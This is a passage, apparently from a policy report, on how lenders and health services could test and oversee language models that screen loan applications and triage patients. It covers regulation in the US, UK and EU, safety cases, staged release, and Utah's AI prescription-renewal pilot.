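The lender can at least test the model's explanation by changing one detail of the application at a time. Suppose the model refuses an application in 19 of 20 identical runs and cites a debt-to-income ratio of 43%. The lender lowers the ratio to 35%, which meets its standard, and the model still refuses in 18 of 20 runs. The lender then restores the ratio and adds two years to the applicant's time in their job, and refusals fall to 3 of 20. Length of employment now looks much more likely than the ratio to be the main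 reason. But the lender can't test every feature, and changing one at a time may miss features that matter only in combination. No US regulator seems to have endorsed this test as a way to write denial notices.

A safer design uses the language model to extract facts and leaves the decision to a conventional score or written rules. The reasons in a refusal notice then come from the calculation that produced the refusal. The model can still misread an income of $61,000 as $16,000, but the notice would cite low income, the true reason for the mistaken decision, so the applicant would have a good chance of recognising the error.

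A lender sometimes has to change a decision and fix the system, not just explain the decision better. If a sentence about an applicant's religion led the model to refuse him, a notice citing his debts would be inaccurate, and an accurate notice would reveal illegal discrimination.

Regulation B also lets lenders tell an applicant what information is missing and set a reasonable deadline for sending it. If a model refuses a self-employed applicant without requesting a tax return, the lender should treat the missing request as a fault in its process, even if the model's reason for refusing is true.

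### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

US fair-lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and a paired test that changes only race or a name can provide evidence of it. Disparate impact means a neutral rule affects groups unequally, and the lender either can't justify this or could serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory rule.

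Suppose a model refuses anyone with a gap in employment of more than six months, and this rule excludes 20% of women and 10% of men who meet the lender's other standards. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" in an application wouldn't reveal this difference, because both copies would contain the same gap. An impact analysis would reveal it, and analysts would then check whether employment gaps help predict default once the lender knows the applicant's credit history. If they don't, the rule excludes a larger share of women without improving the lender's predictions.

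Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give such cases low priority, and in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed that the rule no longer recognise these claims. The same proposal would restrict special purpose credit programmes, which direct credit to disadvantaged groups. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) records the August 2026 withdrawal of a joint statement by several agencies about those programmes. A lender should check the version of Regulation B in force on the date of each decision.

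Stopping all testing for unequal effects would be risky. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't reverse that ruling. States also have their own laws. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a decision made today could come under review during a later administration.

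In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its underwriting model. She alleged that the model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. The case didn't concern a language model, and no court ruled on the allegations because the case was settled. A test that compared two copies of an application with only the name changed would have missed the alleged problem, because both copies would have listed the same college.

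### Quality control in mortgages

US mortgage lenders already check samples of their work because the companies that buy their loans demand it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed buyers, require lenders to review loans after closing. Reviewers recheck income, employment, assets and other facts against the original evidence. Fannie Mae lets a lender choose a random 10% of its loans or a statistical sample. For a margin of error d and an expected defect rate p, the usual sample size at 95% confidence is:

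n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the lender expects defects in 5% of loans and wants a margin of error of two percentage points, it needs a statistical sample of about 456 loans. A lender that closes 20,000 loans in the period would have to review 2,000 under the 10% option.

Reviewing a sample of closed loans could catch a language model that misreads bank statements, provided reviewers check the statements themselves and don't rely on the model's summary. It can't catch wrongful denials, because a rejected application never becomes a closed loan. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has long asked lenders to include rejected applications in their quality control. A lender using a model could do the same for all its lending and have reviewers check whether each rejection met the lender's own standard.

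Both companies have also begun to set requirements for AI. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac's guide has required lenders that use AI or machine learning on loans they sell to it to maintain a governance programme that includes risk assessment, monitoring and audits. A lender that breaches this contractual obligation may have to buy back loans or may lose the right to sell them, so the requirement can matter more to a mortgage lender than unenforceable guidance from a regulator.

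### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no law comparable to the EU AI Act, and British lenders instead work under financial rules, equality law and data protection law. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority has principles for managing model risk at larger banks. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Under the Act, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the lender can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

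Data protection law adds rights for people who face significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An automated refusal of credit would normally be such a decision. The lender has to tell the applicant about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. As with the OCC's test, putting a person's name on a file may not count as meaningful involvement.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests ways to organise that involvement in its audit toolkit. ICO's *Human review* suggests logging reviewers' decisions, including what they considered when they overrode the system, and testing the process on a sample of decisions. It also recommends having a way to re-review or overturn decisions if a reviewer has made serious mistakes. Its optional measures include "mystery shopping", in which testers supply misleading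 information to see how the reviewer responds, much like inserting files with known errors. The toolkit describes ways to meet the regulator's expectations, while the rights themselves are law.

### When triage software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, subject to some exclusions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the maker's claims and at other evidence of intended use, so a disclaimer doesn't always settle the matter. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software that meets four conditions:

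- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A tool that reads a nurse's notes and suggests a level of urgency might meet the first three criteria. The last is harder to meet because, under the FDA's guidance, urgency is a reason to doubt that a professional can review a recommendation properly, and emergency triage is urgent by nature. A language model's written explanation also may not show the nurse the basis of its recommendation.

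In January 2026, the FDA revised its decision-support guidance to say it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance had favoured tools that offered a list. The change may help makers of tools for clinicians, but it concerns enforcement, and the four conditions in the law remain.

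This exclusion doesn't cover consumer chatbots that advise patients, because it applies only to software for health professionals. That doesn't automatically make them devices. OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as a source of health information and says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. If a company advertised the same model for deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance, it would have a much weaker case for avoiding device rules. A patient may type the same question and follow the same advice in either case. Because regulation depends on intended use, millions of people can use a general product for triage without its maker having to prove how well it triages.

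If the software is a medical device, the maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, depending on the risk and whether a similar device exists. The maker also has to control changes to the product. It can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, which could cover retraining within fixed limits, but an unannounced switch to a different underlying model would be hard to fit into such a plan.

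In the UK, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. Software that assesses symptoms to suggest a diagnosis or level of care is likely to be a device, while software that only books appointments is not. Many symptom checkers have entered the British market in the lowest risk class, where makers largely certify their own compliance. A device mark on such a product is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the company has checked how often it misses emergencies.

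### Clinical safety in the English NHS

The English NHS has two further standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys and uses the software. The maker and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

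The maker and the GP practice have different work to do even when they start from the same hazard. Suppose a triage tool might not ask whether a headache came on suddenly. The maker could make the question compulsory and test whether the tool still asks it when the patient mentions something distracting. The practice has to consider that some of its patients may not understand the question in English, and that nobody may read the tool's output between Friday evening and Monday morning. The maker can't control either risk, so the practice needs its own measures, such as an interpreter or a message directing weekend patients to an urgent service.

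Safety officers commonly rate each hazard by combining its likelihood with its severity, each on a five-point scale. The severity rating depends partly on how many patients a failure could harm. A safety officer who treats a model's systematic error as a series of separate accidents, like a tired nurse's mistakes, will therefore rate the hazard too low.

Neither standard sets a maximum rate of under-triage or specifies how to test a language model. A maker could produce a complete hazard log with very little evidence for its estimates of likelihood. The practice should therefore ask what test supports each estimate, how many emergencies the test included and which version of the product it used. The risks need to be reassessed after significant changes to the software, so the supplier has to announce those changes.

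### How services audit triage today

Health services already check the triage that people do. NHS 111, England's telephone triage service, records its calls, and auditors listen to a small sample from each call handler every month. They check whether the handler asked the questions properly, understood the answers and reached the right outcome. Emergency departments have senior nurses re-rate past cases and compare the new ratings with the originals.

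Sampling a few calls from each handler makes sense for people, because they differ, but it would be a poor way to audit a model. A service that checks four calls a month from each of its 500 handlers audits 2,000 calls, but it would audit only four if a model took all the calls and was counted as one handler. The service should instead sample by symptom, urgency and type of patient, because a model's errors are likely to cluster by these factors.

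Audits can also hide missed emergencies through their choice of denominator. US trauma centres often use a method called the Cribari matrix to judge whether they summoned the full trauma team for the right patients. It calculates:

under-triage = severely injured patients without the full team / all patients without the full team

over-triage = other patients with the full team / all patients with the full team

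Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured patients are severely hurt. The hospital summons the full team for 90 patients, 60 of them severely hurt and 30 not. The other 910 include 40 severely hurt patients. Under-triage is 40/910, or 4.4%, and over-triage is 30/90, or 33%. Both figures meet the traditional targets of at most 5% for under-triage and 25–35% for over-triage, yet the hospital failed to summon the full team for 40% of its severely hurt patients.

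The formula measures how likely it is that a patient who didn't get the full team needed it, which is a legitimate measure. But its 4.4% isn't comparable with the 52% under-triage reported for ChatGPT Health, because that figure's denominator included only emergencies.

### What each regime requires

The table leaves out the April 2026 model-risk guidance because it excludes language models.

| Regime | Legal force | Before use | During use | After harm |
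|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner framework | Guidance for examiners, with no new duties for banks | May define the purpose, classify the risk and test | May monitor results and keep human review substantive | May find everyone affected, assess harm and verify repairs |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Law | No approval of the model, but the ban on discrimination applies from the first decision | Notify applicants, give accurate reasons and keep records | Regulators can act and applicants can sue |
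| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rules | Contract | Have a quality-control plan; Freddie Mac also requires AI governance | Review samples of closed loans | Report serious defects and possibly buy back loans |
| UK data protection | Law, with ICO guidance on how to comply | Assess the impact of high-risk data use | Inform people and offer human intervention | Reconsider contested decisions and possibly pay compensation |
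| FDA device rules | Law, with guidance on which software counts | Obtain clearance or approval where the device needs it | Maintain quality controls and manage changes | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device |
| UK device rules | Law | Show conformity and register the device | Monitor safety on the market | Report serious incidents and correct the product |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory NHS standards in England | Maker and user each complete a hazard log and safety case | Reassess risks when the software or its use changes | Investigate incidents and update the safety case |
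| Existing triage audits | Mostly service contracts and professional standards | Train staff and check their competence | Review samples of calls or cases | Review the incident and retrain staff or change the process |

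## What an assurance file could contain

The European Union's AI Act classes both loan screening and emergency triage as high-risk and requires suppliers and users to keep evidence about them. That evidence could fill much of an assurance file, the collection of claims, evidence and limits that someone relies on when approving a system for use. But the Act sets no maximum error rate for either use, so a lender or hospital still has to decide what its evidence needs to show.

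### What the EU AI Act requires

*Annex III* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists most high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", and point 5(d) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Because point 5(b) concerns people, it doesn't cover a model that only screens companies. Point 5(d) may not cover a tool that sorts routine requests to a GP, although such a tool could still be high-risk as a medical device.

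A supplier can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as copying a borrower's accounts into a standard format. Systems that profile people, for example by predicting their economic situation or reliability, don't qualify. A data-entry tool that began to influence risk ratings would probably lose the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on preventing circumvention.

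The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU published an amending regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Leaseurope, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028. Triage software that is a medical device may have the later date. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

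The supplier has most of the duties, but the lender or hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and tell people that it is helping to decide their case. Before first use, lenders and public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

| Duty | Errors it could bring to light | How someone could comply without finding them |
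|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Any error for which the supplier sets a limit in advance and runs a test | Set the limit on overall accuracy |
| Logging | Cases that resemble a known mistake | Record everything and read nothing |
| Human oversight | Errors that a reviewer can recognise from the file | Appoint a trained reviewer who has 72 seconds per file |
| Accuracy | Under-triage or wrongful denials, if the supplier reports them separately | Declare a figure from easy cases |
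| Lender's or hospital's own duties | Faults that appear only with local patients, applicants or staffing | Follow the instructions and file the training certificates |
| Monitoring after sale | Missed emergencies, and errors that arrive with an update | Count complaints and follow up nobody else |
| Serious-incident reports | Deaths, serious injuries and breaches of rights, such as discrimination | Report only what patients or applicants bring forward |

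The risk-management duty may be the most useful, because the supplier has to choose its measures and thresholds before testing and can't pick a lenient threshold after seeing the results. But the supplier could still choose a measure that hides serious errors, such as overall accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 patients have an emergency, a tool that misses all 100 and gets everyone else right is 99% accurate.

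Logging and incident reporting requirements offer limited protection. Suppliers and users must keep logs for at least six months, but loan arrears may take longer to appear, so the assurance file should set a longer period. A supplier normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. A wrongful denial doesn't usually count as a serious incident unless it breaches someone's rights, so a model could refuse thousands of qualified self-employed applicants without triggering a report.

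For a stand-alone system in either use, the supplier normally assesses the system's conformity itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should help lenders that want to compare results by ethnicity.

### How a safety case works

A safety case, which engineers have long written for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways, is a written explanation of why people should rely on test results. It starts with a claim, such as "this tool misses at most 5% of emergencies at this clinic". The evidence might be a test on past emergencies. The argument connects the two by listing what must be true for the test to support the claim: the past cases resemble future ones, the clinicians rated them correctly, and the clinic uses the same product that it tested.

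A safety case should also list its defeaters, the findings that would make the claim unsafe to rely on. If the tool misses 12 of the next 100 emergencies, that result directly contradicts the claim. If the supplier replaces the model, the old test may still be sound but no longer applies to the product in use. If the clinicians saw the tool's ratings before giving their own, the evidence was poor from the start.

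Writing out the argument can expose a weak step. For example, anyone who used the 52% from the ChatGPT Health study as the product's general miss rate would have to state that two patients can represent all emergencies, a claim few clinicians would endorse.

The evidence also has to match the claim about training. If a supplier claims that its new preference data stopped the model from agreeing with patients who play down their symptoms, it needs a controlled retraining experiment to show that the data caused the change. A hospital can rely on tests of the finished product if it claims only that the product seldom agrees with such patients.

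### An illustrative file for loan screening

The limits in this example and the next are illustrative and are not recommended standards.

Suppose a lender wants a model to refuse some applications for personal loans of up to $10,000 without human review. The lender claims that at most 3% of these refusals go to people who meet its written standard. The claim covers salaried applicants and one exact version of the model and its instructions. Self-employed applicants go to a loan officer because the lender hasn't tested the model on enough of them.

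Reviewers could support the claim with 95% confidence by checking about 305 randomly chosen refusals, provided they find no more than four wrongful ones. At ten minutes per refusal, this would take about 51 hours. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass 81% of the time, but one with a rate of 2%, which is also within the limit, would pass only 27% of the time. A lender that expects a rate close to the limit therefore needs a larger sample. The file would also need paired tests, because a model could meet the overall limit while treating applicants differently because of their names.

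The 3% limit would still allow 240 wrongful denials among 8,000 refusals a year. Whoever approves the system should see the number of wrongful denials as well as the percentage.

The lender also needs to decide in advance when to stop automatic refusals. Each month, reviewers could check 100 new refusals. If at least four are wrongful, the software stops refusing applicants and sends the files to loan officers. If the true rate of wrongful refusals were 1%, this would happen by chance about once every four and a half years. If the rate rose to 6%, the next monthly check would catch the change 86% of the time. An unannounced change of model version should also stop automatic refusals immediately.

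After any change to the model or instructions, the lender runs its stored applications through the new version and draws another 305 from the new refusals. If the written standard is the same, reviewers can reuse their judgements of applications they have already checked and read only the others, so a small change to the prompt might take an afternoon to test.

### An illustrative file for triage

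A clinic wants a tool to sort online messages from adults during opening hours. The clinic claims that the tool gives at most 5% of emergencies a response slower than an immediate call from a nurse. Children and anyone writing outside opening hours use the existing telephone service.

The clinic could support this claim by testing the tool on about 235 distinct past emergencies, provided it misses no more than six. A tool with a true miss rate of 2% would pass 81% of the time. In some of the cases, the tool should get the decisive fact only if it asks for it. The clinic also needs to limit over-triage, perhaps by requiring that at most 15% of non-emergency patients get an immediate call. Otherwise, a tool that sent everyone to a nurse would pass.

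One easily missed defeater is that the clinic's 235 emergencies may exclude patients on whom the tool does worse, perhaps because their symptoms were less typical. This could happen if the clinic found the emergencies by searching hospital admissions, which would miss patients who went to a hospital outside the linked records.

A single clinic sees too few emergencies for a monthly error rate to be much use as a stop condition. With 50 contacts a day and one emergency in 100, it sees about ten emergencies a month, and a tool that misses 2% of them would miss about one every five months. The clinic should therefore act on single events. It could suspend the tool for neurological symptoms after a missed stroke, until a clinician has tested it on similar cases, and suspend it altogether after a death that may be linked to it. The clinic should also stop using the tool if nurses take more than,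 say, 15 minutes to call back, because the claim depends on an immediate call.

Stopping use of a tool is realistic only if the old service can take over. A clinic that has cut its telephone staff may have nowhere else to send patients, and so keep using a tool it no longer trusts.

Rerunning the 235 cases after an update takes little effort, although a clinician may have to write new replies if the tool has started asking different questions. The clinic should keep some cases out of routine testing, because if someone rewrites the prompt ten times and keeps the version that scores best on the same 235 patients, the score will overstate how well the tool handles new patients.

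### Releasing the system in stages

Tests on past cases can't show how staff will react to a model's advice or how its errors will affect people. An institution can learn about these gradually by limiting what the model is allowed to do at first.

| Way of releasing the system | What the institution can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running it unseen beside current practice | How the model handles real cases, while its errors affect nobody | How staff use its advice, and which questions a chatbot would have asked |
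| Human approval of the first cases | Errors that a reviewer recognises | Errors that the reviewer shares or accepts, and anything rare |
| Limited groups | What happens when people act on the output | Errors that affect the groups left out |
| Full use | Rare errors and differences between small groups | Nothing by design, but everyone is exposed to errors that earlier stages missed |

Running the model unseen alongside the current method lets a lender check some of the model's refusals. The current method will approve some applicants the model would have refused, and the lender can later see whether they repaid. Once the model's refusals take effect, the lender can no longer collect this evidence. In triage, the clinic can follow up patients whom the nurse and the model rated differently. It should also follow up a sample of those they rated the same, since both could be wrong.

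A cautious institution would probably start by running the model with its outputs hidden from staff, then use it for a limited group with human approval of its decisions, and let it act alone only on the kinds of case in which it has passed.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a staged release in which an AI system decides whether to renew a prescription or send the request to a physician. The task resembles triage because the system has to notice when a routine request needs a doctor. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. Doctronic, which runs the service, uses generative AI, but the agreement doesn't describe how the underlying model was trained.

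The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the prescription label or bottle, and the system checks the details against a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.

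Human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic reports monthly to the state on approvals, denials and agreement with physicians, and it must report any harm it learns about. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

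The agreement lists many measures, including physician agreement and how often pharmacists ask for a review, but sets no numerical pass mark for any. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that the system must show "consistent safety" before it enters the second phase. Without a number, the company and the state could disagree about whether the same results meet that standard.

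In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the state refused. State officials and the board have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The same article reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of recommended cases. The system referred the other requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

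The 97% agreement rate is a generous estimate. Second physicians reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it should have asked. The sample was also small. If it contained 250 requests, physicians would have declined to support about five of the 180 recommended renewals, or roughly 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. The state has begun an independent review.

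About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the state considered harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

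After about seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians checking every renewal. This counts in the programme's favour, since nobody had moved it forward just because time had passed. But Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases, whereas under the signed terms physicians would review the renewals of all 1,000 patients in that phase. Sampling 10% would leave about 900 patients' renewals unchecked.

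Utah authorised three more clinical pilots in October 2026, again with less physician review in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new programme includes evaluators from outside the companies. In one pilot, a system writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams. Two physicians must approve each prescription during an opening stage that lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. Even if none of 100 patients received an unsafe prescription, the true rate of unsafe prescriptions could still be as high as 3%. That rate may be tolerable for an acne cream, but 100 patients would be far too few for a drug that can cause fatal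 bleeding.

### When the supplier can change the model

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may well help patients, since physicians thought nearly a third of the referrals were unnecessary. But the five months of results would then describe an earlier system. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require an updated system to repeat a phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar, that suppliers may change an adopted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

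The institution making the decisions should hold the evidence it relies on, including the test cases with their correct answers, the results for each version of the model, the decision logs and the reasons for choosing each limit. If the supplier holds the only copy, the institution can't check a disputed result or change suppliers without starting again. The institution should also withhold the correct answers from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the model to those cases, deliberately or not. Testing a hosted model means sending it the case descriptions, so the contract should ban training on them.

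A supplier can tell customers which part has changed without disclosing its training data or intermediate versions. New preference data is a reason to look closely at cases in which patients suggest a harmless explanation for their symptoms, whereas a new base model gives customers reason to distrust all the old results. If the supplier considers its tests at each training stage confidential, an independent assessor could read them and report the relevant findings to customers.

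The contract should also guarantee advance notice of model changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available for comparison. Some suppliers may change a model without notice, which a lender could detect by running the same 200 applications every night. If random variation normally changes two or three decisions from one night to the next, and one night 15 change, the lender should stop automatic decisions and ask the supplier what happened.

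The AI Act supports some of this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank that repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to assess people's creditworthiness can itself become the provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties. Such a bank would need to negotiate for evidence before buying, because a large model developer has little reason to supply it later to one small customer.

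### Objections

**Some small institutions would need years to collect enough cases for a test.** A clinic with 50 contacts a day would need nearly two years of new contacts to collect 235 emergencies, and a credit union that refuses 80 applicants a year would need almost four years to collect 305 refusals. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendments ease requirements for certain categories of business, but shorter forms don't reduce the number of cases a test needs.

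Sharing the work helps more, because twenty similar clinics could together collect the emergencies in about a month, and each could then check a smaller local sample. Any gap in the common test would affect every clinic, so the local samples should concentrate on patients whom the test represents poorly. A credit union with 80 refusals a year could instead have a person make them. At six minutes each, they would take eight hours a year, so automation would save very little time.

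**The file may replace the safety work it describes.** This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger and had become a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it had largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

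A lender or hospital could make the same mistake with a popular model. To guard against this, it could pay someone outside the project to look for defeaters and give that person access to the product as well as the file. Examiners can also ask when the evidence last caused the institution to delay, restrict or stop a system. If it never has, either every system was acceptable or nobody was using the file to make decisions.

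**Waiting can harm people too.** Suppose a service sees 400 emergencies a year, current practice misses 10% of them, and a new tool would miss 4%. Delaying the tool by six months would then mean 12 more missed emergencies. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello describes patients who can't easily visit or afford a physician to renew a prescription, and argues that the Utah pilot deserves thoughtful analysis instead of outright dismissal.

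This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, but it depends on knowing both miss rates. If the tool would miss 16%, the same six-month wait would prevent 12 missed emergencies. The service can shorten the wait by measuring current practice while it runs the tool with its output hidden, and by releasing the tool first where the alternative is worst. A patient who would otherwise go without blood-pressure tablets for a month has more to gain from an imperfect renewal system than a patient who can see a doctor tomorrow. The service should still measure what happens to the patient who would have gone without tablets, because poor access to doctors also makes a mistake harder to correct.

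**Nobody has agreed on an acceptable error rate for these uses.** No regulator has set one, and a single number would be hard to defend because some missed emergencies are much worse than others. An institution can base its limit on its current error rate for the same cases and the relative weight it has chosen to give each type of error. If nurses miss 8% of emergencies, a limit of 5% requires the tool to do better than the nurses. The institution would need to state a reason for a limit of 10%, such as a large reduction in waiting times.

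Matching present practice isn't always enough. If loan officers already wrongly refuse 20% of qualified self-employed applicants, a model that wrongly refuses 19% is slightly better but still unacceptable. Averages can also hide harm that shifts from one group to another, as when a new triage tool misses fewer emergencies overall but more among patients who speak little English. The institution should therefore set error limits for the groups most at risk as well as for everyone together, and publish them with its results so that applicants, patients and examiners can challenge the limits.
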